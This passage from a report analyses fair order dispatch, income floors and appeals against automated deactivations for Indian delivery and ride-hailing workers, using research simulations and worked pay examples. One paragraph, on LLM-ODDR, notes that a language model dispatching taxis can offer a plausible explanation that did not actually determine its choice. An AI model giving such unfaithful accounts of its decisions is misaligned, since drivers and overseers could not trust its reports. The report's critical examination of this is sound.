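Whether this is fair depends on why those riders had earned more. Gupta and colleagues used the platform's real delivery records to check whether the high earners were better at the job. Average extra delivery time differed by only 11 to 68 seconds between the riders who would gain and those who would lose. They conclude that the high earners worked in better places and were not more skilled, which makes their advantage luck under Dworkin's principle.

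But location is partly a choice. A rider who has learned which streets get busy at seven, and rides there at half past six, has made an effort that should be rewarded under Dworkin's principle. Swiggy encourages this with a heatmap that directs riders to nearby areas with many orders, described in its post *A New App To Empower our Delivery Partners*. A heatmap addresses the same inequality by moving the rider instead of the order, but the rider pays for the fuel, and the advantage shrinks as more riders follow the map. If a platform used FairFoody, riders would have much less reason to go where customers are.

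Riders in the simulation never change their behaviour, so it can't show how real riders would respond. In a live system, a rider could log in, refuse most offers and keep a low average, which would put them at the front of the queue. To prevent this, the platform would have to stop counting logged-in time for riders who refuse offers. It would then have to decide which refusals were reasonable, because a rider who turns down an unsafe trip should not lose logged-in time for it.

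### Simulated orders and simulated pay

The incomes in these tests are simulated and are not what Swiggy's riders earned. The orders, restaurants, roads and shifts came from real records, but FoodMatch and FairFoody each assigned the orders in a simulation, and Gupta and colleagues calculated pay with their own formula, which has no fee per order, incentives or fuel costs. The Gini of 0.518 is therefore the inequality that FoodMatch would have produced under that formula. Inequality in Swiggy's real payouts may have been higher or lower.

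The most important assumption is that riders earn the full rate on the way to the restaurant, so sending a distant rider raises both the rider's income and the platform's bill. If an app paid only for the trip from the restaurant to the customer, the far rider in the worked example would ride four minutes more than the near one for the same fee and pay for the extra fuel. To check whether a platform shares orders fairly, an auditor should first ask which part of the journey it pays for.

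Later tests support the direction of the result but not its exact size. Nair and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FairFoody, reran both methods in City B. They found Ginis of 0.63 for FoodMatch and 0.09 for FairFoody, compared with 0.512 and 0.047 in the original study. They also found that FairFoody made riders work longer to deliver the same orders.

Singh, Kumar and Chakraborty (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Online Service with k Servers*, tested the methods on a quieter sample of 1,034 orders and 650 riders, taken from the first eight hours of data for one of the cities. FoodMatch left 379 riders with no income, FairFoody left 268, and their own method, Doc4Food, left 223. Doc4Food assigns each order as it arrives, without waiting for a batch, to the rider with the lowest total earnings among those who can reach the restaurant in time. Under FairFoody, 170 orders had to wait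 at the restaurant because the rider arrived after the food was ready, compared with 2 under FoodMatch. This does not contradict the low rate of late deliveries in the original tests, which measured lateness against the looser 45-minute promise to customers.

Doc4Food follows Rawls and tries to raise the lowest income, but the same study shows that this aim can encourage unnecessary riding when pay depends on distance. The researchers calculated the best possible assignment with every order known in advance and riders paid by distance. Without a limit on travel, every rider received an equal reward of about 19,000 units, partly because the calculation positioned riders away from their next order so that they would travel further. When the researchers capped total travel, the equal reward fell to about 8,500. Where pay depends on distance, an objective that raises pay therefore needs a limit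 on distance too.

### Weighing drivers against passengers

A different approach weighs both sides in a single objective. In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) used a month of records from a taxi platform in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. For every request, they checked whether any available taxi was closer than the one that got the job. None ever was, so the platform was sending the nearest driver. An auditor can repeat this simple test wherever the positions of idle workers are available. Under the nearest-driver rule, the lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income.

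Their method, which Gupta and colleagues call 2SF, minimises

$$\lambda \times \text{inequality among drivers} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{inequality among passengers}$$

The weight λ runs from 0, which considers only passengers' waiting, to 1, which considers only drivers' income.

Sühr and colleagues also tried letting the worst-off drivers choose their passengers first. When they defined worst-off by income per active hour, inequality almost disappeared, but drivers' total income fell by 42% and the distance they drove to reach passengers nearly tripled. Their formula, unlike FairFoody's, subtracts the cost of driving to the passenger from the driver's income, so sending distant drivers made incomes more equal by making most drivers poorer.

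When the weighted method used λ = 1 and measured income per hour, inequality on the researchers' index rose from 0.083 to 0.453. The software was set to raise every driver to the highest hourly income any driver had achieved, but a driver who had a few good trips and then went home left a target that nobody could reach. The software got closest by favouring drivers with few hours, whose averages a single trip could change, and it left long-hours drivers with almost nothing. The researchers suggest comparing drivers only with those who are currently free. With λ = 0.5 the problem disappeared, but inequality per hour fell by less than 1%.

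Gupta and colleagues adapted 2SF to food delivery and compared it with FairFoody. With λ = 1, 2SF's Gini was about 0.32 in all three cities, roughly seven to nine times FairFoody's, and it failed to deliver 23% of City B's orders within the promised 45 minutes. But 2SF missed that limit for 20% of City B's orders even with λ = 0, when it considered only delivery time, so the comparison does not prove that weights are worse than limits.

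Many of those late orders were probably never delivered, and so were left out of the average delivery time. With λ = 0, 2SF's average in City B was 14.5 minutes. If that average had included a fifth of orders taking over 45 minutes, the rest would have averaged about 7 minutes, less than the 9.3 minutes meals took to cook on average. When a platform reports an average delivery time, an auditor should ask whether it includes orders that failed.

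Abhijnan Chakraborty is an author of 2SF, FairFoody, Doc4Food and the study by Nair and colleagues, so the agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation. The papers also compare each new method with the group's earlier ones.

### Later ways to put fairness into dispatch

A platform can take income into account without replacing its dispatch software. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) adds a bonus to the score that the software already gives each pairing of driver and request. The bonus grows with the value of the request and with how far the driver's past income is below average. Drivers above the average get a negative bonus, except in one variant that only helps those below. Swiggy's software already produces such scores, so a similar bonus would fit its design. Because the bonus uses total income, a platform would need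 to divide income by logged-in time to avoid favouring part-timers.

The same flaw affects a 2026 study set in Bengaluru. SAPV, Palanivel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider–Order Assignment*, minimise a sum of four terms: the distance to the pick-up, the delivery time after it, waiting at the restaurant, and a fairness term. The fairness term squares the number of orders each rider has delivered, including any new ones, and adds up the squares. Giving a rider with *c* orders one more raises the sum by

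$$(c + 1)^2 - c^2 = 2c + 1$$

so each further order costs more, and the software prefers riders with few orders. But the count ignores hours. Suppose one rider has delivered 8 orders since noon and another has delivered 3 since logging in an hour ago, and it is now 8 pm. One more order adds 17 to the sum for the first rider and 7 for the second. The second rider gets the preference, despite having received three orders an hour against the first rider's one.

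The study aimed to compare solvers, including quantum algorithms, and its tests show little about riders' income. SAPV and colleagues generated 40 random problems of each size, with riders and orders scattered across the city, and measured each solver's total cost, running time and broken limits. Total cost combines the fairness term with the other three terms, so a solver can score well without sharing orders evenly.

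Other methods share out zones or travel instead of individual orders. *FairAssign* (Singh, Das and Chakraborty, 2023) uses a lottery to assign drivers to zones, with the odds set so that each zone has enough drivers and expected travel is as low as possible. *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders* (2025) studies deliveries from a single hub, which resembles a dark store. It aims to give no worker a greater travel burden than they would have under a nearly equal division. That protects a rider from getting all the long trips, which matters where long orders pay less per kilometre, as in the GigSaathi records. However, dividing distance equally does not ensure equal pay.

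"Fairness" in a paper's title can mean fairness between passengers rather than workers. *HCRide* (2025) reports a 5.39% improvement in passenger fairness on ride-hailing data from Shenzhen and New York. It also reports meeting drivers' preferences 10.21% better than earlier methods.

*LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to dispatch taxis, with drivers' income among its goals. The model also explains its choices in ordinary language, which the researchers present as an advantage over opaque software. Drivers might find these explanations easier to read than a table of weights, but the explanations would still need checking against drivers' records, because a language model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its choice.

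### From simulation to a live trial

There is no public report of an Indian platform using workers' past income to assign live orders. The research described here relied on recorded trips or generated orders. Lyu and colleagues, for example, used Manhattan taxi records and acknowledge that their system costs more to run than ordinary methods. A private trial can't be ruled out, because Fairwork does not report what the platforms' outside auditors found.

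Commercial research still tends to judge dispatch by measures other than how evenly couriers are paid. *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization* (2026) uses a method for reducing income disparities among couriers as a baseline, but the measures it describes are the value of orders and the distance couriers travel.

A platform could test income-aware dispatch by alternating it with the old method, without permanently changing a whole city. Switching weekly would work better than switching daily, because FairFoody lets a rider who had a poor Monday catch up on Tuesday. Zones should alternate in different orders, so that a festival or a week of rain does not affect only one method.

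The platform would then compare pay per logged-in hour, after fuel costs, for the lowest-paid tenth of riders, the median rider and the top 5%, along with late orders and distance ridden. It would also have to track how many offers riders refuse, where they choose to wait, and whether riders who lose orders leave for a rival app, because simulations leave these out.

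## Guaranteeing a minimum income for logged-in time

When a platform has more riders than its orders can support, sharing orders evenly leaves all of them short of a decent income. To address this, Nair and colleagues designed Work4Food, a dispatch method that guarantees riders a minimum income. The software steers orders towards riders who have not yet earned the minimum, and the platform pays the difference to anyone who still falls short.

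### Turning a wage into a promise of work

Work4Food first converts the floor into working time. The work guarantee ratio, *g*, is the amount of working time the platform promises for each logged-in hour. At *g* = 0.25, a rider who logs in for 8 hours can count on 2 hours of paid work. If only 1.5 hours turn up, the platform pays for the missing half-hour anyway. For a rider with *A* logged-in hours and *W* hours of working time,

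$$\text{top-up} = p \times \max(0,\ gA - W)$$

where *p* is the pay for each hour of working time. To make the promise worth the floor *F*, the platform sets *p* = *F*/*g*. With a floor of ₹60 and *g* = 0.25, *p* is ₹240, because the rider has to earn an hour's floor in 15 minutes.

Like FoodMatch, the software collects orders for three minutes, combines some of them and matches the batch to riders. The weight on each pairing is the working time it would add beyond the rider's guarantee. Work inside the guarantee adds nothing to the weight, since the platform owes the rider that money whether or not an order comes. To account for the customer, the weight also includes FoodMatch's measure of extra delivery time.

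Suppose three riders have each been logged in for four hours, so that each has a guarantee of 60 working minutes so far. If the software simply adds the two terms, the weights for one new order are:

| Rider | Minutes worked so far | Minutes this order takes | Minutes beyond the guarantee | Extra delay for the customer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 30 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 54 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
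| C | 72 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Rider A gets the order despite being furthest away. A much longer delay would have reversed the choice.

### Why the cost stops falling at ω

The platform must choose *g*, and the best choice depends on how much work there is. Let ω be the riders' total working time divided by their total logged-in time. Nair and colleagues assume that *g* does not affect the total amount of work, and that the software fills every guarantee it has enough work to fill. There are then two cases.

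If *g* is at most ω, there is enough work for everyone and the platform pays no top-ups. Its cost is the rate times the work, (*F*/*g*) × ΣW, which falls as *g* rises. If *g* is above ω, the work runs out before the guarantees do. No rider goes past their guarantee, and the platform tops up all the missing hours:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{g}\sum W + \frac{F}{g}\left(g\sum A - \sum W\right) = F\sum A$$

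The working time cancels, and so does *g*. What remains is the floor times all logged-in hours.

Suppose the floor is ₹60 and ten riders each log in for 8 hours on a day with 20 hours of work, so ω = 20/80 = 0.25.

| *g* | Pay per working hour | Pay for 20 hours of work | Top-ups | Total cost | Average per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ₹300 | ₹6,000 | ₹0 | ₹6,000 | ₹75 |
| 0.25 | ₹240 | ₹4,800 | ₹0 | ₹4,800 | ₹60 |
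| 0.5 | ₹120 | ₹2,400 | ₹2,400 | ₹4,800 | ₹60 |

In the last row the platform has promised 40 hours of work but has only 20, so half its bill is top-ups. Nair and colleagues prefer *g* = ω to the higher values that cost the same, because above ω the work can be divided unevenly. At *g* = 0.5, five riders could each ride for four hours while the other five did no work, and each of the ten would take home ₹480.

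The theorem minimises the platform's cost. As the last column shows, raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.25 saves ₹1,200, all of it from riders' pay. At the "optimal" *g*, every rider earns the floor and no more. A regulator who uses the formula should therefore set the rate per working hour separately, so that a platform can't cut it whenever work becomes more plentiful.

The platform must pay at least ₹4,800 whatever *g* it chooses, because the floor guarantees ₹60 for each of the 80 logged-in hours. It can only pay less by having fewer logged-in hours. An eleventh rider who waits all day may speed up a delivery or two and costs nothing without a floor, but can add ₹480 to the bill with one. If the platform lets in only five riders, ω doubles to 0.5, the rate per working hour can drop to ₹120 and the bill halves to ₹2,400. Those five each earn the same ₹480 as before for twice the riding, and the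 other five earn nothing. If the rate had to stay at ₹240, the bill would stay at ₹4,800 and the five would earn ₹960 each, so the platform would save nothing by excluding the others.

### The test in City B

Nair and colleagues ran Work4Food on the same food-delivery records that earlier teams had used for FoodMatch and FairFoody. In City B, ω was about 0.25, as in the example. With *g* = ω, the simulation gave these results:

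| Measure | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of income per logged-in hour | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Work per rider (hours) | 2.31 | 3.26 | 2.19 |
| Average delivery time (minutes) | 15.91 | 16.08 | 16.68 |
| Orders later than 45 minutes | 0.15% | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| CO₂ emissions (tonnes) | 245 | 364 | 239 |

Work4Food comes close to FairFoody's income equality without the extra riding, because it evens out earnings partly through payments to riders. FairFoody's riders worked about 50% longer for the same orders. Customers wait 46 seconds longer on average than under FoodMatch.

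The researchers report that Work4Food costs the platform up to 25% less than FoodMatch or FairFoody when all three methods include the same guarantee, with top-ups. No platform that runs a FoodMatch-like system today pays such top-ups, so the more relevant comparison is with FoodMatch without a guarantee. In City B, in the paper's units, FoodMatch paid riders 1.75 for their work and Work4Food paid 1.85 in all, or about 6% more. FairFoody paid 2.46.

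Top-ups made up 0.21 of that 1.85, although the theorem predicts none at *g* = ω. The theorem assumes that orders can reach any worker who needs them, but real orders cluster at mealtimes and on certain streets. A platform that budgets from the formula alone will underestimate its top-ups.

The same software can also work against riders. With *g* = 0, it guarantees no income and just keeps paid working time low. In City B this made it 20% cheaper than FoodMatch, with deliveries 1 minute 45 seconds slower. An auditor of a platform that uses a "guaranteed income" dispatch method should ask for the values of *g* and *p*, since the name alone doesn't show what riders are guaranteed.

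### Turning riders away at log-in

Riders in the same city can expect very different amounts of work, which a single ω doesn't reflect. Someone who logs in at the edge of town at 3 pm can expect less than someone in the centre at 8 pm. Work4Food can therefore forecast each rider's working time. When riders log in, they tell the app how long they plan to stay. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression then uses each rider's log-in and log-off times and location, the number of riders online and the flow of orders to predict how much work the rider will get. It compares the rider with past riders and gives the most similar ones the most weight. The researchers trained it on one weekday and one weekend day of data for each city.

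If a rider is forecast to get 1.6 hours of work in an 8-hour shift, the rider's personal ω is 0.2. At ₹240 per working hour, that comes to ₹48 per logged-in hour, ₹12 below the floor. One version of Work4Food rejects this rider, while the dynamic version accepts the rider but lowers the guarantee to ₹48.

Turning riders away cut top-ups by up to 70%. In City A, it also raised average delivery time from 16.45 to 17.1 minutes and average work per rider from 1.70 to 1.94 hours. If total work stayed the same and the average covers only admitted riders, the software turned away about one rider in eight. In Cities B and C, average work per rider barely changed.

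The equality figures don't measure the effect on riders who are refused a login, because the Gini leaves out anyone who never logs in and so has no income per logged-in hour. Refusing riders early does help them somewhat, because they can open another app or go home instead of waiting all afternoon. But if the forecast is wrong, the refused rider bears the loss, and nobody will notice because there is no record of what the rider would have earned.

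The dynamic guarantee is more transparent but provides a weaker income floor. Riders learn at the start what the platform expects to pay, which few of them know now. But the platform can lower the guarantee, so it can always meet it. In City B, the Gini coefficient under dynamic guarantees was 0.33, three times its value under the common guarantee.

Nair and colleagues also tried guarantees tied to ratings. A rider rated 3 out of 5 gets *g* = ω, and each point above or below 3 raises or lowers the guarantee by 10%. In City B the guarantees ran from 0.2 to 0.3, and the work riders received followed closely, from 0.212 for the lowest-rated group to 0.293 for the highest. The dataset has no ratings, so the researchers gave each rider a random number from 1 to 5. The test therefore shows that the software can hit unequal targets, but not that ratings measure good service. Workers' accounts of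 vague complaint tags suggest that they often don't.

Rating-based guarantees also leave low-rated riders below the floor. At ₹240 per working hour, a rider rated 1 is guaranteed 0.2 × 240 = ₹48. To raise this to ₹60, the platform would have to pay everyone ₹300 per working hour. In the ten-rider example, with two riders at each rating, that would increase the total cost from ₹4,800 to ₹6,000. A platform that wants to reward good service could instead pay a bonus on top of a common floor.

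### What New York's apps did

New York City introduced minimum pay for app-based food-delivery workers in late 2023 and let the companies calculate it in two ways. According to Documented's *City Data Shows Success of NY Minimum Wage for App Workers*, they could pay $17.96 for every logged-in hour, or $29.93 for every hour spent on deliveries and nothing for waiting. The second rate is the first divided by 0.6, so the two methods cost the same when workers spend 60% of their logged-in time on deliveries.

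An app with 100 hours of deliveries would owe $2,993 under the second method. Under the first, it would owe $3,592 if its workers were logged in for 200 hours, but only $2,245 if they were logged in for 125. An app could therefore pay less by limiting the time workers spend logged in. According to Fortune (2024), companies could choose the method afterwards, so workers might wait a week to learn which one applied. Companies also owed nothing to a worker who made no deliveries, however long that worker had waited.

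Uber Eats soon made workers reserve their hours, as Documented's *500 Complaints and Counting* (2024) describes. The company gave priority to those with the most trips in the previous 28 days and a high acceptance rate. DoorDash also capped the number of people working at once.

Supporters and critics of the law largely agree about what followed. James Parrott, an economist who advised the city on it, told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that online hours fell even though orders rose, and that deliveries per hour rose by about a third. Full-time workers said they were earning more. Uber called the law a "job killer" and pointed to 12,000 fewer workers. Chamber of Progress (2026), an industry group, accepts that pay rose but says deliveries became concentrated among a smaller core workforce, with more than 27,000 people on Uber Eats' waitlist at one point. Some of them may have been working for other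 apps. The amount of delivery work did not shrink, but fewer people did it, for more money, and casual workers lost the most.

For ride-hailing, the city had earlier built utilisation, its name for ω, into the fare. Under the formula in *Regulating TNCs* (2019), where "TNC" means a ride-hailing company, a driver earns $0.631 per mile and $0.287 per minute, each divided by the company's utilisation rate. A 5-mile, 20-minute trip pays about $17.80 if drivers are busy half the time and about $14.80 if they are busy 60% of the time, so a company that lets too many drivers wait must pay more for each trip. Lyft objected that this favoured Uber, whose larger size gave it higher utilisation, and small Indian platforms could make the same complaint.

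### What the model leaves out

Work4Food guarantees income before fuel and other costs. Goyal puts fuel and maintenance at about 20% of a Zomato rider's earnings, which reduces a ₹60 floor to ₹48. To leave riders with ₹60, the platform would have to guarantee ₹75. Riders with long trips would still be left with less, since fuel use depends on distance. Seattle's rule accounts for distance by requiring 74 cents a mile as well as 44 cents a minute, though only for active time.

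In the model, riders take every order, but under a top-up a rider earns nothing extra from an order that leaves them below the guarantee. Someone who has worked one hour of a promised two will collect ₹480 for the shift whether or not they accept another half-hour order, and accepting it means paying for fuel. Real guarantees therefore come with conditions on refusals, and much of a guarantee's value depends on which refusals the platform excuses.

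A rider logged in to two apps at once for 8 hours could receive two minimum incomes for the same waiting time. To prevent this, platforms would have to share log-in records, or each would have to count waiting time only when the rider is free to take its orders.

The simulation keeps riders' hours fixed, but a guarantee may draw people in or keep them online longer. If the ten riders in the example stayed for 10 hours instead of 8, with no extra orders, the bill would rise from ₹4,800 to ₹6,000. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied Lyft after it introduced an earnings guarantee and clearer pay information. Drivers worked longer hours and spent a larger share of them on trips, so both hourly and per-trip earnings rose. The study suggests that platforms' own guarantees might replace legal minimums. That goes too far for waiting time, because Lyft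 promised drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay, which gives them nothing in an hour without passengers. Lyft also introduced the guarantee and the clearer pay information together, so it is hard to tell which of them drivers responded to.

### The guarantees Indian platforms offer

Business Standard reports that Fairwork gave BigBasket and Urban Company a point each for guaranteeing the minimum wage, using hourly minimums in Bengaluru of ₹78.1 for semi-skilled and ₹84.3 for skilled domestic services.

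Such a guarantee would probably cost Urban Company little. The company reports in its *Shareholders' Letter & Report* (2026) that its active workers took home an average of ₹28,322 a month between April and December 2025. Its earnings index converts this to about ₹313 an hour, based on an average of 91 hours a month on the platform. The company says those hours include travel but does not mention waiting. If workers were logged in for 200 hours a month, the same income would still come to ₹142 an hour.

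The ₹45,000 monthly guarantee that Ganga, the Urban Company worker in Faridabad, described to Krishnamurthy must work differently. The company's top fifth of workers averaged ₹42,418 and its top tenth ₹47,471. The overall average of ₹28,322 is too low for most workers to have qualified for ₹45,000. Either the guarantee's conditions exclude nearly everyone, or the ₹45,000 is before deductions. An auditor should ask how many workers received it last month.

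Urban Company's newer service, InstaHelp, sends housekeepers at short notice and shows what income support can cost while demand is thin. It lost ₹61 crore on 1.61 million orders in the last quarter of 2025, about ₹380 an order. In its shareholders' letter, the company attributed the loss to hiring and training, customer acquisition and "early earnings support", which appears to be a form of top-up. It expected the loss per order to fall as workers became busier. In the next quarter, InstaHelp lost ₹119 crore on 2.7 million orders, about ₹440 each, based on figures in Urban Company's *Q4 FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The published accounts do not separate earnings support from marketing, so its share of the loss is unknown. Chief executive Abhiraj Singh Bhal told investors that in the older services, busier workers earn more and cost the company less to deploy, which is the benefit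 of a high ω.

### What a floor would mean for delivery

Delivery pay is much closer to the minimum wage. Goyal's average of ₹102 an hour for Zomato riders in 2025 covers all logged-in time, including waiting (Public TV), so it is the right measure for judging an income floor. A rider working 10 hours a day for 26 days would gross about ₹26,500 and keep about ₹21,000. The Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union replied that ₹21,000 works out to about ₹81 an hour, with no paid leave, social security or accident cover (Business Today, 2026).

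With the same 20% deducted for costs, a rider must gross ₹97.6 an hour to earn Bengaluru's ₹78.1 minimum. That is less than ₹5 below Zomato's national average, so many riders probably gross less than ₹97.6. The cost of a floor depends on how much hourly pay varies between riders, which Zomato has not published. If one rider grosses ₹82 an hour and another ₹122, the platform owes the first a top-up of ₹15.6 an hour. If dispatch moved ₹20 worth of orders an hour from the second rider to the first, the platform would owe nothing. This saving is the best argument for combining a floor with income-aware dispatch.

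In its 2023 reply to Fairwork, Zomato said that in three large cities everyone who logged in for 26 days and at least 8 hours a day was paid more than the minimum wage. The claim covers only the most regular riders and apparently counts their pay before fuel costs. It also includes riders who log in for more than 8 hours, and a rider who logs in for 12 hours a day can exceed a monthly minimum meant for 8 while earning less than the minimum per hour.

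Zomato's main objection to fixed schedules is that most riders are part-timers. In April 2023, about 60% of them logged in on fewer than 15 days. Outlook Business' *'Jobs Flexibility, 10% Pay Hike'* quotes Goyal describing this pattern as "true gig-style participation rather than fixed schedules". This is a stronger argument against a monthly salary than against an hourly floor, under which someone who works 20 hours is paid for 20 hours. The objection is more convincing as a warning that a floor could lead platforms to fix schedules, since New York's apps responded to one by scheduling shifts. But many Indian platforms already make workers book slots, so their riders have lost some flexibility without gaining a floor.

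Unions have mostly asked for monthly sums. The groups behind a strike on New Year's Eve 2025 demanded a minimum of ₹24,000 to ₹40,000 a month, according to DW. That is ₹115 to ₹192 an hour over 208 hours (26 days of 8 hours), or ₹92 to ₹154 over the 260 hours in Goyal's example. Nobody can calculate the cost of the demand until the groups specify the hours and whether workers would pay for fuel out of the minimum. The Gig & Platform Service Workers Union makes a narrower case. Its member Preeti Choudhary told The Quint that International Labour Organization standards allow piece rates only if they guarantee the minimum wage, which is also the principle behind Work4Food's top-up.

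The Economic Survey of January 2026 also took up the idea, partly to narrow the cost gap between regular jobs and gig work. It reported that about 40% of gig workers earn under ₹15,000 a month (Outlook Business' *40% Gig Workers Earn Below Rs 15K/Month*). Because so many gig workers are part-time, a monthly figure can't show whose hourly pay is low. Someone who earns ₹15,000 for 100 hours of work makes ₹150 an hour.

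The Survey's per-task minimum would be harder to set correctly than its hourly one. To deliver ₹60 per logged-in hour, a 20-minute order must pay ₹80 if riders are busy for a quarter of their logged-in time, and ₹40 if they are busy for half of it. The 41 Blinkit orders that riders reported to the GigSaathi project averaged ₹48 for about 20 minutes, which meets a ₹60 floor only if riders are busy for at least 42% of their logged-in time. A per-task minimum therefore needs a measure of this share, ω, for each platform, updated as recruitment changes. Otherwise, hiring more riders will reduce what the minimum delivers per logged-in hour.

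Whichever form India chooses, the rule must also cover who gets to log in. New York's apps gave priority to people with the most recent trips, which makes it harder for newcomers and people returning from illness to get hours. A platform could instead set aside some hours for a lottery or for riders who have had few slots that month. Its regular report should include the hours riders requested but did not get, alongside pay per logged-in hour.

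## Making penalties and deactivations open to challenge

When an app wrongly locks a rider out, the rider loses all income from that app, including the pay floor, and the software will probably repeat the mistake unless somebody examines the case.

### One lockout, step by step

Adnan Taqi, an Uber driver in Mumbai, took a selfie around dusk when the app asked for one, and the app locked him out for 48 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022). Days later, it locked him out for a week after another selfie. He suspected the cause was that his hair and beard had grown. He said he had to call the helpline repeatedly while staff told him the server was down.

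Uber uses Microsoft software that turns a face into a set of points and compares them with earlier photos. Poor light, a cheap camera or a new beard can shift the points. The magazine surveyed 150 Uber drivers in India, and almost half said that problems with their selfies had locked them out, temporarily or permanently. It did not explain how it found the drivers, so the true share may be lower.

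The workers and other interviewees who spoke to Kumar and Narayanan described what tends to happen next on Indian platforms. Pieced together, a typical case runs like this:

1. The software flags a failed selfie, a customer complaint or a set number of infractions.
2. The app locks, sometimes without any explanation.
3. The worker writes to chat support, where a chatbot often answers first.
4. If the chatbot can't help, the worker raises a ticket.
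5. Someone from the support team phones back. Only some platforms let workers call directly.
6. The platform restores the account, refuses, or doesn't reply.

Workers liked chat support for problems during a delivery, such as a customer who doesn't answer. But they complained of missing deadlines, poor answers and unexplained decisions on payouts, penalties and blocked IDs. One worker said the chatbot "only responds based on the data fed into it". Before the pandemic, workers could take such problems to a local company representative, but platforms have since cut most of those staff.

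Two cases from the same interviews need different remedies. One worker sent a selfie in his company T-shirt, but the platform penalised him for not wearing it. Anyone who looked at the photo could have corrected that. A driver on a drivers-for-hire platform said the company deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused it. Confirming that the accident happened would not help this driver. The reviewer would need the authority to ask who caused it and to set the rule aside.

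Smaller penalties can hurt workers nearly as much as a lockout. One interviewee described a food-delivery worker who lost ₹3,200 after a single customer complaint. Zomato says its riders earn ₹102 an hour on average, so that loss equals about 31 hours of work before fuel costs.

### Why a person has to review the flags

Even accurate software flags many innocent people when few workers break the rules. Suppose a platform runs 100,000 selfie checks and 1% of them involve a real violation, such as a borrowed account. The software catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest workers. Platforms don't publish the real figures.

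| | Checks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest workers | 99,000 | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,395 |

Of the 1,395 flagged workers, 495 (35%) did nothing wrong. The software wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest workers, but there are 99 times as many of them as violators. If only 0.1% of checks involved a violation, the same software would flag 90 violators and about 500 honest workers, so 85% of those flagged would be innocent. If a platform blocks accounts based only on the software's flags, a larger share of those blocks will therefore be mistakes as its workforce becomes more honest.

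The assumed error rate of 0.5% may be too low. MIT Technology Review cites an audit by Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain that ran photos of 32,184 Indian election candidates through four commercial face-analysis tools. Microsoft's tool found no face in more than 1,000 of the photos, or over 3%. Failing to detect a face is a different error from a false mismatch, and a second photo may fix it. But if a platform treated every such failure as a violation, 77% of its flags in the example would be wrong.

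Reviewing the 1,395 flags at five minutes each would take 116 hours and cost about ₹23,000 if reviewers earned ₹200 an hour. Without a review, a one-day block on the 495 honest workers would cost them about ₹505,000 if each normally worked ten hours at ₹102 an hour. The platform saves the cost of review and doesn't bear the workers' losses, which helps explain why a company might leave the decision to software.

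If the reviewers cleared 80% of the honest workers and mistakenly cleared 5% of the violators, they would overturn 441 flags, or 32%, and the share of blocked workers who are honest would fall from 35% to 10%. Some honest workers would still be blocked after a careful review, so they need an appeal.

Uber told the magazine that it never deactivates a driver on facial recognition alone, and that at least two people check each mismatch in under 25 seconds. That is enough time to notice a new beard, but the reviewers see the same dark photo that the software failed to match. They would do better with new evidence, such as a second selfie, an identity document or a short video call.

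### A process that can correct mistakes

Before anyone is flagged, workers should be able to read a list of grounds for penalties and deactivation and check their own conduct against it. Uber's *Understanding why driver partners lose account access*, written for drivers in India, lists many grounds, but some are vague. Drivers can lose access for refusing "too many" trips, with no number given, or after reports that they have had a crash, with no mention of fault. Unproven complaints can also add up. If Uber can't confirm a complaint that a driver shared an account, the driver gets a warning, but several such complaints can end the account.

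Penalty rules based on counts are hardest on the people who work most. If one order in 400 brings a false complaint and three complaints in a month trigger a block, an honest rider with 400 orders a month has an 8% chance of being blocked each month, while one with 40 orders has a chance of about 1 in 7,000. Measuring complaints as a share of orders largely removes this unfairness, provided the platform waits until a rider has enough orders for the share to be reliable.

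A platform can notify workers before or after blocking them. Ratings and acceptance rates fall gradually, so a platform loses little by warning the worker first. Kumar and Narayanan propose moving from a warning to a temporary timeout to deactivation, with advice at each stage on how to avoid the next.

The notice should also give **reasons and evidence**. Privacy International, a London-based charity, recommends in *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) that the reasons be specific enough to dispute. A notice that gives the date and the number of deliveries expected and completed meets this standard, unlike one that says only "your deliveries are slower than expected".

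When an app rejects a driver's selfie, Privacy International wants the platform to show the driver how closely it matched their profile photo, what match was required, and how well their earlier selfies had matched. For example, a selfie might score 71% when the app requires 80%. If the driver's past selfies averaged 93%, bad light is a likely explanation, but if they were always near 80%, the profile photo is probably out of date.

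Platforms can reasonably object that a rider who knows exactly how software detects false GPS locations can try to get around it. But a platform can share its evidence without revealing its detection method. For example, it can tell a rider that the app placed them 4 km from the restaurant at 8:14 pm. Privacy International also asks platforms to report whether other workers had location problems at the time, which would help a rider whose phone lost its signal along with everyone else's.

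**Pay during the review** determines whether workers can afford to wait for the result. Uber keeps accounts deactivated during a review, according to its *Understanding why drivers can lose access to their accounts*, which mentions no compensation. In the example, paying all 1,395 flagged workers ₹1,020 for one day would cost ₹1.42 million, most of it going to violators. Paying only the 495 honest workers after they are cleared would cost ₹505,000 but leave them without pay until then. A platform could combine the two by advancing part of a worker's usual earnings, paying the rest on reinstatement and recovering the advance from proven violators. Under any of these options, each day of delay would cost the company money, which gives it a reason to decide quickly.

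The person who reviews a penalty or deactivation needs the power to reverse it and should not be the person who made the original decision. Workers told Sanjay and colleagues that managers often defer to the app. Urban Company told one worker it couldn't help with a missed job because he had not accepted the job. A person was involved in that case but treated the app's record as final. Privacy International therefore asks platforms to publish how much authority reviewers have, what training they receive, how many staff do the work and how long a review should take.

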